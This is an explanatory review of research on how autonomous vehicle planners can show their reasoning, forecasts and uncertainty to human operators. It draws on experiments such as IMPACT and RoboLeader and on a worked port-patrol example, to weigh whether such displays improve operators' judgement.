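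*Assistron* (2026) handles the problem through continuous correction. It controls a robot arm with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In its user study, people rearranged objects into a set layout that the robot did not know. They gave spoken commands and could steer with a joystick, and the robot kept inferring their intent from both. They spent half as much time actively controlling the arm as with the joystick alone. This approach suits a task in which the user can see a mistake as it begins and put the object back, but an operator may not notice a misunderstanding about gate coverage until a boat has come through the gap.

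For such missions, the system should read its interpretation back before it acts, just as pilots repeat an air-traffic controller's clearance so that the controller can catch a mishearing. A planning system should also state the consequences of its plan, because it can repeat an order correctly and still plan badly. A commander who saw only "Inspecting the trawler" could approve the plan without knowing that the gate was about to lose a camera. A more useful read-back would be: "Vehicle 4 leaves the gate to inspect the trawler. Gate coverage falls to 88%, below the required 95%. Proceed?"

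The read-back has to come from the objectives and limits that the planner will actually use, not from a language model's summary of the conversation. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) helps to show what a test of read-back should measure, because it treats the human's understanding of the robot and the robot's perception of the human's intentions as separate stages of a loop, each with its own metrics. Even a commander who fully understands the read-back gains little from it if she approves it out of habit.

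### Scoring the chance of success

Once an objective has a measure and a required level, a system can simulate the rest of the mission many times and summarise how the results compare with the requirement. Let `z` be the predicted outcome, on a scale where more is better, and let `z*` be the required level. Then:

`U = E[max(z − z*, 0)]`

`L = E[max(z* − z, 0)]`

`score = (U − L) / (U + L)`

`E` means the average over all predicted outcomes. `U` is the average surplus above the requirement, counting every failed run as zero, and `L` is the average shortfall, counting every successful run as zero. The score is 1 if every run exceeds the requirement, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the average surplus and shortfall are equal.

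Israelsen and colleagues publish the score in a more general form. They take the ratio of `U` to `L`, a measure that financial analysts use to rate investments, and put its logarithm through an S-shaped curve:

`score = 2 / (1 + e^(−k·log(U/L))) − 1 = (U^k − L^k) / (U^k + L^k)`

The constant `k` sets how steeply the score changes around the neutral point. When `k` is 1, the formula reduces to the simple version above.

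In one example from Israelsen and colleagues, a task has an equal chance of ending 25 points above the requirement or 5 points below it. The average surplus is 12.5 and the average shortfall 2.5, so the score is 10/15, or about 0.67, even though the task fails half the time. Unlike a plain probability, the score reflects the size of the surplus or shortfall. This is reasonable when a small shortfall does little harm, but it would mislead an operator for whom any failure is serious. Israelsen and colleagues also acknowledge that a moderately good score can mean frequent small gains with a rare disaster, or a rare large gain with frequent small losses.

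For pass-or-fail outcomes, `U` is the proportion of successful runs and `L` is the proportion of failures. A third version sorts outcomes into ranked classes, such as "inspected in time", "inspected late" and "never inspected", and counts how many classes each run lands above or below the requirement. It adds one to the count for acceptable runs, because a run that just met the requirement would otherwise contribute nothing.

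The published scores are easy to confuse. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, printed an earlier formula without the logarithm. That formula can't produce a negative score at the required level they used, which was zero. But their robots reported "bad" and "very bad" prospects, which require negative scores, so the printed formula is probably an error. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the score runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. A score of 0.5 is "fair" on this later scale but "good" on the earlier one, so an operator who moved between the two systems could misread it.

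The score is also calculated without testing whether the plan or the simulation is sound. Israelsen and colleagues treat it as one of five factors, alongside the quality of the planning method, the accuracy of the system's model of the world, alignment with the user's intent, and past experience. In one simulation, the delivery truck scored −1 because its planner had not finished its calculation. The forecast was correct for that plan, but an operator who saw only the score might have blamed the roads and cancelled the delivery, when the planner needed more computing time.

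### What people did with the score

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested such reports with 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal and could drive it by hand, let it drive itself, or abort. The task failed if the robot hit a crater, and debris could knock a self-driving robot off course. Participants lost the most bonus pay for failing, less for aborting, and the least for each move by hand. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal as one of five grades, from "very bad" to "very good". For one group the grade came from 100 simulated runs of the task, and for another it was random.

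Teams failed less often with the simulation-based reports than with no reports. They also aborted more often, so part of the improvement came from people giving up on tasks that looked hopeless, which saves the robot but leaves the mission incomplete. How well the robot drove affected the results more than how well it reported.

Participants appropriately drove more by hand when the grade was poor and left more to the robot when it was good, but they tended to follow the reports whether or not the reports were accurate. Their ratings of the robot's reliability and capability rose slightly with the simulation-based reports, though the rise was not statistically significant. This matters little if the aim is calibrated trust rather than higher trust. Another paper on an online navigation task, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), did report increased trust,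 along with better performance and better choices of when to rely on the robot. Both papers used short tasks in a simple setting, where a wrong choice cost the participant a few pence.

These reports came before the robot set off, so their forecasts could go out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, had a simulated robot compare what it observed with what it had predicted. If an observation was surprising enough, the robot recalculated its score and could choose another destination. When obstacles moved during the task, robots that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than robots that assessed themselves only at the start, but there was no difference when nothing moved.

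In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment*, the check for surprises took 0.003 seconds, but each full reassessment took about 46 seconds on average, for a task in which the robot was supposed to drive for no more than 60 seconds. A more sensitive trigger gave more accurate scores but used more computing time. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a real robot, which a person had to drive around an unexpected obstacle. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstration shows that the method can run on a real robot but gives little evidence of how other operators would use it.

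### The port, worked through

Suppose the operator's six vehicles are on patrol at 14:00 when a camera picks up an unknown boat. The planner proposes sending vehicle 4. It forecasts gate coverage of 88% over the next hour with vehicle 4 away. It simulates the inspection 1,000 times, and in 870 runs vehicle 4 reaches and inspects the boat within 10 minutes. It also forecasts that vehicle 4 will return with 24% of its fuel left.

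| | Activity display | Objective display |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | "Vehicles 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 on patrol" | "Coverage 88%, required 95%: below limit" |
| Unknown boat | "Vehicle 4 heading north-east at 18 knots" | "Inspected within 10 minutes in 87% of simulated runs" |
| Fuel | "Vehicle 4: 61%" | "Vehicle 4 returns with 24%, required 20%" |

The activity display is accurate but shows no sign of a problem, while the objective display shows that the plan will break one of the operator's own requirements. She still needs the activity display, because she can't close the gap at the gate without knowing where the other five vehicles are. It is better to show the objectives first and let her open each one to see the vehicles and tasks behind it.

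The percentages are clearer when she converts them into minutes. A requirement of 95% allows the gate to go unwatched for 3 minutes in an hour, while coverage of 88% leaves it unwatched for a little over 7. Showing the coverage forecast as a score would be less informative, because the score would be −1 whether every simulated run came out at 88% or at 40%. For this objective, the display should show the shortfall itself.

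For the inspection, the pass-or-fail score is 0.87 − 0.13, or 0.74, which does not depend on how late the failures are. Suppose the successful runs finish 2 minutes early on average and the failures 4 minutes late. Then `U` is 0.87 × 2 = 1.74, `L` is 0.13 × 4 = 0.52, and the score is about 0.54. If the failures are 12 minutes late instead, `L` rises to 1.56 and the score drops to about 0.05. The same 870 successes can therefore look good or close to neutral, depending on which version the designer picked. The operator learns more from "87% in time, and about 12 minutes late otherwise" than from any of the three scores.

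The 87% is also an estimate from 1,000 runs, so chance alone could move it by about 2 percentage points either way. A mistake in the simulation could move it much further, and more runs wouldn't correct it. If the simulation assumes a calm sea and the wind is rising, all 1,000 runs share the error. The objective "within 10 minutes" also doesn't specify how often it must be met. Without a threshold, such as "in at least 90% of cases", the system can't determine whether 87% is a departure from the objective.

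The operator now has to choose between diverting vehicle 4, which would probably get the boat inspected but would break the coverage requirement, and keeping it on patrol, which would protect coverage but leave the boat uninspected. Averaging the two objectives into one mission score would hide this conflict. Israelsen and colleagues allow a separate score for each outcome, which keeps it visible. The scores don't show which objective matters more, but the commander's intent might. It concerns unknown boats reaching the fuel berths, and an unknown boat is already here, which favours sending vehicle 4. But if the commander suspects that the boat is a decoy, the seven minutes at the gate are the greater danger. The planner could also offer a compromise, such as moving vehicle 2 closer to the gate, with its own forecasts for all three objectives.

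### When the measure is healthy and the purpose is not

The main weakness of the whole approach is that a measure can stay above its required level while the mission fails, so the display can be green when the port's fuel berths are exposed. A requirement of 95% gate coverage allows the gate to go unwatched for 3 minutes in every hour, which is long enough for a boat travelling at 20 knots to cover a nautical mile. If the gap comes at the same time every hour, anyone watching the port can learn when to approach. The software may also count the gate as covered because a camera is pointing at it, even though fog has made the picture useless.

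In the running example used by Israelsen and colleagues, a gang pursues a delivery truck through a road network. The truck gains points for reaching its destination, loses points for being caught, and loses a few more for every step it spends on the road. The penalty for each step looks harmless, but it encourages riskier routes, so the score mainly measures the truck's ability to arrive quickly and reflects little of its ability to evade the gang.

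They divide the problem into two questions. The first is whether the system ranks outcomes as the user would, which existing methods can estimate from people's choices. The second is whether the system's model of the task includes everything the user cares about, and they know of no technique that answers it. The second question matters more for the port, because the 95% requirement is what the operator asked for, but the model doesn't include fog.

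Designers can reduce the risk by pairing measures that fail differently, such as total coverage and the longest single gap. They can also choose measures closer to the mission's purpose, such as counting a boat as inspected only when a person has seen a usable picture of it. A crew can test the measures in an exercise by having a friendly boat try to reach the berths while every indicator stays green. If the boat succeeds, the requirement needs to change.

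Another approach is to monitor the assumptions behind a forecast. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues) presents a method in which the robot tracks whether its assumptions hold and uses this to estimate its chance of success. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that checks whether the first is correct. At the port, such a system could detect that its cameras no longer see as far as the coverage calculation assumes, and mark the 95% as doubtful. It would help only with assumptions that someone had listed.

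The operator may notice the fog before any of these safeguards detects it. She therefore needs to be able to mark an objective as failing even when its indicator is green, and to see the commander's original sentence next to the numbers used to represent it. She might still not overrule a green indicator, since participants in Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's experiment readily followed reports that were random.

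## What experiments find when operators see more

A display can change what operators do without improving their judgement. Experimenters can test for better judgement only if the planner sometimes gives bad advice. If it is always right, an operator who accepts everything without looking does as well as one who studies every explanation.

### The standard design

In the usual experiment, a participant supervises simulated vehicles while a software agent recommends plans. She accepts each recommendation or chooses an alternative. Some recommendations are wrong, for example because she has read an intelligence report that the agent lacks. Experimenters compare several versions of the display, often built from the SAT levels. The plainest version shows only the plan, and fuller versions add reasons, forecasts and uncertainty. There are five common measures:

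- Correct acceptance is the share of right recommendations that the participant accepts.
- Correct rejection is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects.
- Response time is how long she takes to decide.
- Workload usually comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which she rates mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and her own performance.
- Trust comes from another questionnaire, which asks, for instance, how deceptive the system is when it suggests a decision.

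Neither acceptance nor rejection is informative alone. Suppose the agent makes eight recommendations, five right and three wrong, to four imaginary operators.

| Operator | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every plan | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 5 of 8 |
| Rejects every plan | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 8 |
| Rejects any plan she has doubts about | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 5 of 8 |
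| Checks each plan and misjudges two | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 6 of 8 |

The operator who never looks ranks best of the four if judged by acceptance alone. The total number of correct decisions can also mislead, since blind acceptance and heavy suspicion both produce five. Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 gives a simple summary. The result is 0 for anyone who treats right and wrong plans alike, whether she accepts all, half or none of them, and 100 for someone who makes no mistakes. It roughly measures calibrated trust, using what the operator does rather than what she reports feeling.

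### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, used this design in a laboratory version of IMPACT, the planning system for one operator with several vehicles. College students chose between a main plan and a backup that the agent offered for each mission. Each student completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The agent's main plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

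*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes the task in more detail. Before each mission, the students monitored the vehicles and received four messages, only two of which mattered. They then had to compare the plans on speed, sensor coverage and the vehicles' capabilities.

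The simplest display showed only an instruction, such as which boat should search which sector. The second added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic, whose wedges varied in size and colour with each factor's importance. The fullest added forecasts and their uncertainty. It showed the agent's uncertainty by making a wedge or vehicle icon transparent and by including statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

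The table shows the results. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the gain over the plainest one. The first row is calculated from these figures, and the last two columns are calculated from the rates.

| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Sum minus 100 | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 31 | about 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 54 | about 80% |
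| Plan, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 70 | about 86% |

Students with the plainest display did only slightly better than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting every main plan. Showing reasons improved correct acceptance and correct rejection by similar amounts. The fullest display raised correct rejection by 14 percentage points, with only a small, statistically insignificant change in correct acceptance. Bhaskara concludes that the information about uncertainty led students to question bad recommendations. General suspicion is unlikely to explain the result, because suspicious students would also have rejected more of the good plans.

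The experiment can't separate the effect of showing uncertainty from the effect of showing forecasts, because the fullest display introduced both. It also doesn't establish how the benefit would carry over to other systems. A statement that fog may affect speed helps an operator catch a bad plan if fog is part of the reason the plan is bad. If a planner assigns high confidence to a bad plan, the display may include no such statement.

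More information did not slow the students down or raise their reported workload. Mercado and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research in which better performance had come with drawbacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes one example, a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues. People using an automated classifier identified more targets correctly when they could see how accurate and certain its sensor data were, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload.

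The students also trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plainest. The agent was wrong equally often with every display, so perhaps students trusted it more because they could see when to overrule it. Their higher rejection rate fits this explanation.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, again used a task in which participants defend a base with a mixed team of vehicles. To separate the effects of uncertainty from those of forecasts, they compared three displays. The first showed the agent's plan and reasons, the second added forecasts, and the third added uncertainty as well. They also moved most of this material to an area below the map, where it appeared as text and sliding scales. Uncertainty messages described what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed in order to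 continue planning. In one case, the agent lacked information about how long a search would take and assumed that the missing man would be found quickly.

Participants again performed best with the fullest display, and their reported workload did not rise. But this time, when the display showed more, they took significantly longer to decide, presumably because they were reading it. This delay matters most in fast missions.

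Trust also rose, but in different ways. Mercado's students trusted the agent's suggestions more, but not its analysis of information, whereas in Stowers's experiment trust in the analysis rose. Opinions of the display were also less favourable in the later experiment. According to Bhaskara, an early account of that experiment reported that the display with uncertainty had the lowest usability scores of the three, but did not report whether the difference was significant. People may therefore dislike the display that helps them most, which is a reason not to choose a design by asking users which they prefer.

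Together, the two experiments support showing both reasons and uncertainty, but the evidence for showing reasons comes from the students in Mercado's experiment. Stowers and colleagues had no version with the plan alone, so their experiment can't show how much the reasons contributed.

### Keeping track of the squad robot

An operator often has no plan to approve and only needs to know what a machine is doing. Experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member, the small supply robot that accompanies soldiers on foot, examined this situation. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports the main experiment, in which participants watched a simulated environment for threats and followed the robot on its display. The robot made its own decisions, so participants had no recommendations to accept or reject.

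Every participant used four displays, in varying order:

1. The basic display showed the robot's surroundings, location, resources and goal, and what it had inferred about the squad.
2. The next added the robot's main motive for its current action, such as saving time or saving resources.
3. Another added predictions, including how much of its resources the robot would use. One, two or three red blocks stood for low, moderate or severe use.
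4. The fullest added uncertainty. A solid block next to a half-transparent one meant that resource use would be low and might become moderate.

When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and the participant answered questions about the robot's status, its reasoning and what would happen next. This method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), does not rely on participants to judge their own awareness, because their answers are either right or wrong.

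Participants scored similarly on the robot's status with all four displays. They understood the robot's reasoning better when the screen included predictions than when it showed only the robot's status and motive. They also predicted its future state better than with either of the two simpler displays. These differences were modest, accounting for around 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in these two scores. Reported workload and usability did not differ between displays.

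These results don't match the SAT levels neatly. Showing the robot's reason did not significantly improve understanding of its reasoning, but showing its predictions did, at least compared with the display that had only the reason. A forecast of heavy fuel use, for example, may make it easier to see why a robot is taking a detour. Participants also had an advantage on questions about the robot's future when they used the two of the four displays that showed its predictions, so higher scores on those questions partly show that they had read the screen. Reading the screen is necessary for awareness, but it doesn't show that participants would have noticed an error in the predictions.

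The fullest display brought no further gain. Trust fell slightly between the third and fourth displays, but neither that fall nor any fall in awareness was significant. The result is therefore weaker support than Bhaskara takes it to be for the view that operators can have too much information. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) also report that showing uncertainty did not raise trust further, but they do not report a collapse in trust.

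The task more likely explains the difference from IMPACT. A student who must accept or reject a plan can use a warning about fog immediately. Someone who only watches the robot makes no decision that depends on whether a block is solid or half-transparent, so she loses nothing by ignoring it.

### What the reviews found

Individual experiments can mislead, but reviewers were slow to combine them. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* systematically reviewed safety-critical fields because nobody had yet done so for the experimental support for transparency. Bhaskara's earlier review covered five studies: early reports of the IMPACT and squad robot work, a further report of the IMPACT task, a route-planning study, and two sets of convoy experiments with RoboLeader, counted as one study. Each outcome was measured in only some of the five.

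| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Bhaskara's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 3 | Lowest with the least information, but only Mercado's study reported it separately and in full |
| Correct rejection, reported separately | 1 | Rose with reasons, and again with uncertainty |
| Response time | 3 | No change, except in one route-planning experiment, where it rose |
| Situation awareness | 1 | Rose when the display included predictions |
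| Workload | 3 | No change |
| Trust | 3 | Inconsistent |
| Usability | 3 | Inconsistent |

Showing operators the system's reasons generally helped. Adding further information helped less reliably, and in one convoy experiment a single extra detail undid the benefit. In theory, more transparency improves operators' decisions by giving them a more accurate understanding of the system. Bhaskara points out that four of the five studies measured neither operators' awareness nor their understanding, so they can't show that decisions improved for this reason.

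Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the SAT model, described the evidence more confidently. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), they wrote that performance "consistently" improved across the squad robot and IMPACT experiments as agents became more transparent. That is fair for IMPACT, but with the squad robot, operators' awareness scores stopped rising before the fullest display. Jessie Chen also co-authored all five studies in Bhaskara's review. Five studies from one circle of researchers, with similar displays and tasks, provide less support than five independent ones.

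Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined the effect sizes from ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Combining results this way gives a small experiment with a striking result less weight than it might get in a written summary. The finding does not prove that transparency has no effect, because the benefits of some displays could be offset by the distraction others cause, and the ten studies may have been too few or too varied to settle the question.

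Researchers also cite a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens for a more favourable conclusion, that transparency can be associated with more accurate use of automation without longer decision times or higher reported workload. The two conclusions are compatible because accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice is only part of most tasks. An operator can do it well but still finish late or use too much fuel. The case for transparency is therefore stronger for decisions about a machine's advice than for overall performance.

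A newer meta-analysis, *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which the system or the operator shifts tasks between the two as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and reduced workload by about 0.50. These figures measure the effect of shifting tasks, not of transparency. Johnson writes that trust was better calibrated when systems showed who was in control and why, but gives no separate effect size for transparency. The result is consistent with the IMPACT findings but does not test them.

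### Students, simulators and unusually bad advice

The IMPACT participants were students who were new to the system and used it for a few dozen short missions at most. Trained operators might gain less from an explanation because they already know how the planner behaves, or more because they can recognise a weak reason. Lyons's warning about studies with novices applies here, and the results don't show which is more likely.

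More realistic tests are possible. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes tests in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, which reproduces far more of the surrounding work than a choice between two plans does. For military teams, an equivalent would be an exercise in which trained crews use the display for days alongside their other duties.

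The value of an operator's checking also depends on how often the planner is wrong. Mercado's agent was wrong in 37.5% of missions, and few commanders would field a planner that bad. Suppose instead that a planner is wrong in 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and that an operator accepts and rejects plans at the same rates as operators using Mercado's fullest display. She catches about 40 of the 50 bad plans but also rejects about 105 good ones. She is right 89% of the time, while an operator who accepts every plan is right 95% of the time. Her checking still reduces total harm if accepting a bad plan does at least 2.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is plausible for many military decisions.

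In practice, automation bias would probably lead an operator who is used to good plans to reject fewer good ones and miss more bad ones. An experiment with three errors in every eight missions keeps participants unusually alert.

Mercado's displays had another advantage over real ones because their supporting information was always accurate, even when their recommendations were wrong. The students never saw a false reason or a forecast based on a faulty sensor, so the experiment shows how people use true explanations but not whether they can spot false ones.

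The finding that workload does not rise depends largely on questionnaires. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016) describes a convoy study in which participants reported slightly less workload as they saw more of the agent's reasoning, but psychophysical measures did not match these ratings. A participant may report an easy task because the display helped or because she stopped checking. To tell which, experimenters need to compare her workload ratings with her rejection rate and, ideally, with records of where she looked.

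### The same task on a screen and on foot

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated vehicles. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (September 2026), Dallas, Getachew and colleagues tested how much that matters by running the same task virtually and in the real world. Participants guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of two patrolling robots. People playing hackers tried to take over a server by holding down a key for 30 seconds, and a participant could interrupt them by coming within a metre. Participants also had to vent the servers as they heated up, and above 80°C they could do so only by walking to the server.

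The robots sent alerts to a phone, and a monitoring room displayed their video and the server temperatures. Fourteen people did the task on foot with real robots. Another 14 did it on a computer screen, moving through a replica of the buildings at their own measured walking speed. Both groups completed three 15-minute trials and had the same information, so the experiment compares real and simulated settings, not levels of transparency. It neither confirms nor contradicts the older IMPACT results.

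Performance, trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. But with 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation or more, so it doesn't show that the settings are equivalent. In their workload ratings, the people on foot reported more physical demand and those at the screen reported more mental demand.

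The groups also worked differently. People on foot mostly stayed in the monitoring room and went out when something happened, and some described the robots as pagers or "glorified security cameras". People at the screen more often patrolled, tried to predict the next attack and spoke of the robots as assistants. The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each person belonged to, which may have exaggerated the contrast, but the difference in movement is easy to understand because walking between buildings is more tiring than pressing a key.

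A simulator could therefore give display designers the right average score for the wrong reasons. A richer map of the robots might help people planning a patrol at a screen but add little for someone on foot who is already watching the video feeds and can't walk any faster. It might instead help the people on foot more, since they spent more of their time in front of the monitors.

Dallas and colleagues measured awareness by pausing the task for questions, as in the squad robot experiment. They also measured how well people met the objectives, by recording how long the servers were under a hacker's control and how long they were overheated. People at the screen did better on both measures if they had higher awareness scores, but there was no significant link for people on foot. The groups are too small for firm conclusions about this difference, but the result is a reason not to treat a good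 awareness score as proof that an operator is meeting her objectives.

Few transparency experiments measure objectives so directly. The IMPACT studies come close, because the right plan depended on the commander's intent, but they score only the choice of plan. An operator could choose well and then fail to notice an hour later that the plan was no longer working. To test this, an experimenter could let an operator approve a sound plan, make the plan fall short of one objective without triggering an alarm, and time how long the operator takes to notice with each display. In the port example, the experimenter would move one vehicle slightly off its patrol and wait for the operator to notice that the gate is unwatched.

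## When more information does not help

In the IMPACT experiments, operators made better decisions when the display showed them more. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that people caught most of a software agent's mistakes when they were told why it recommended re-routing a convoy. But much of the improvement disappeared with a very small addition, when people were also told how old the agent's information was.

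### The convoy experiments

In the first of two experiments, 60 people, mostly of student age, each supervised a convoy of three vehicles driving through a simulated town. The agent, RoboLeader, suggested a detour six times in each of three half-hour missions. Twelve of the 18 suggestions were right. In the other six, messages from the commander showed that the convoy should stay on its planned road. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from headquarters.

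One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third group saw both and how long ago RoboLeader had received the report, for instance one hour. The last column of the table shows the same summary score as for IMPACT, calculated from the group averages.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 | Sum minus 100 |
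|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 | 39 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 72 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 50 |

Adding the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds, but adding the age of the report then more than doubled them. Both changes were statistically significant. The small differences in the third column were not, so the second group's advantage didn't come from rejecting everything.

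Wright and colleagues suggest that the third group got its result because the extra information either overwhelmed people or was ambiguous. Ambiguity is the more convincing explanation, because the addition was only a few characters long and reported workload did not rise. Someone who learns that a bomb report is four hours old has to work out whether it is too old to act on, and the message didn't help with this. A better message might be "Bomb reported 4 hours ago. Command reported the road clear 10 minutes ago." This is longer than the message that failed, but it leaves the operator less to work out.

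Participants also rated the most helpful display lowest for trust and usability. Wright and colleagues suggest that the people who used it were more critical of the agent, which would explain both their low ratings and their better decisions.

The second experiment, with another 60 people, gave everyone a map that now showed hazards on the detour as well as on the planned route. RoboLeader's explanations also listed each hazard and how much weight it carried. The three groups accepted an average of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues still see signs that the age of the report encouraged complacency, but the differences were not significant, and groups of 20 are too small to show whether it did.

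The fuller map made participants less dependent on the agent but did not make them better at choosing a road. They got 13.2 to 13.4 of their 18 decisions right, compared with 14.1 to 15.7 in the first experiment. Since they accepted fewer bad suggestions, they must have rejected more good ones, roughly three or four out of 12 instead of about one. They also took about 11 to 12.5 seconds over each decision instead of about 8. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright's (2016) doctoral dissertation on the same experiments, also reports that people with the fuller map rejected more of the agent's suggestions, however much of its reasoning they saw.

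### The transparency paradox

Many writers blame overload when extra information does harm. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so each addition to a screen competes with what is already there. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, turn this idea into a mathematical theory. They propose that explanations make people question their own judgement, which uses up mental capacity and weakens their sense of control over the decision. In the theory, the sense of control, `A`, changes from moment to moment as follows:

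`dA = μ(I)·A·dt + σ·A·dW`

`μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05·I − 0.01·I²`

`I` is the amount of explanation, from 0 to 5. The first term is the general trend, and the second adds random variation, and `σ` sets its size. The sense of control tends to grow when `I` is below about 1.5 and shrink when `I` is above that. It starts at 1, and the person stops engaging with the system when it falls to a threshold of 0.5. When `I` is 4, this takes about 25 minutes on average. People with a larger working memory have a lower threshold and stay engaged longer.

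These predictions have not yet been tested against human data, though tests with people were under way when the paper appeared. Margondai and Mouloua chose some of the model's constants to reproduce a pattern in which a moderate amount of explanation works best. They then simulated thousands of users and compared the results with their own equations, which checks the calculations but not whether real people respond this way. Some of the published figures also don't match the equations. With no explanation, the formula gives an average sense of control of about 2.7 after 100 minutes, but the paper's table lists 1.27.

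In one of the earlier experiments the paper draws on, physicians scored 55% with explanations of how a model worked overall and 81–87% with explanations of the particular case. But this experiment compares two kinds of explanation, so it can't show how much explanation is too much. The convoy results also fit the theory poorly, because two messages of almost the same length, with similar reported workload, had very different effects.

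Even in the simulation, constant full explanation led to better decisions than no explanation, with quality scores of 6.4 and 4.1 respectively. The theory therefore doesn't justify giving operators no explanation. A designer worried about too much reading can first show the facts that could change the decision and provide the rest on request.

### Too little time

An operator may understand every item on a display and still not have time to use it. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft start from the concern that time pressure can make people use automated advice less accurately and increase their workload. Their experiment, in which people managed uninhabited vehicles, tested whether greater transparency can offset these effects.

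More transparency can make decisions faster or slower. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that people used automated advice more accurately, and reached correct decisions faster, when they could see more of the reasoning behind it. But participants in Stowers and colleagues' experiment took longer with fuller displays. An explanation probably saves the operator time if she would otherwise have to search for the information herself, and slows her down if it only gives her more to read.

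The convoy experiments can't settle this, because they put little time pressure on the decision itself. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion. The simulation then paused until they had decided, whereas a real convoy would have kept moving.

Designers can work backwards from the time available. Suppose an unknown boat will reach the port's fuel berths in 60 seconds and a patrol vehicle needs 40 seconds to intercept it. The operator then has 20 seconds to read the display, decide and give the order. If the display takes 15 seconds to read, she has 5 seconds left, which is too short for a radio call to check the boat's identity. She would have to make such checks earlier, or the commander would have to decide beforehand what the vehicles should do with an unidentified boat.

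The display also has to show the operator what will happen if she does nothing. In the convoy experiments, RoboLeader kept the convoy on its original road when a participant didn't acknowledge a suggestion in time. An operator who doesn't know whether the system will continue or stop if she doesn't answer can't tell how urgently she needs to.

### Persuasive reasons for bad advice

A reason can make bad advice more convincing. If the port's planner recommends moving vehicle 4 because "radar shows a boat to the north", the operator may picture the boat and stop asking whether the radar is right. More specific reasons are easier to imagine, even when they are false.

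In the first convoy experiment, reasons mostly had the opposite effect, but the conditions were favourable. Participants could compare RoboLeader's reason with the commander's messages, and had all the information needed to choose the right road without the agent. An operator who depends on the system for both the advice and the evidence cannot check the advice this way. Participants in Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's experiment, who followed even random reports of a robot's confidence, were closer to that kind of dependence.

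In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) writes that dashboards showing part of an AI system's process or conclusions are important, but warns that they also add complexity, which can compromise human control.

Another response is to have the operator form a view before she sees the advice. Margondai and Mouloua cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that delaying advice makes people less likely to anchor on it and can improve accuracy. This suits a plan that a team prepares hours ahead, but is much harder to fit into a 20-second decision. For those decisions, the display could show the reason for the recommendation beside the best evidence against it, preferably from a different sensor.

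### More vehicles than attention

Roboticists use a simple formula, called fan-out, to estimate how many vehicles one person can supervise:

`number of vehicles = (time a vehicle can work unattended / time each check takes) + 1`

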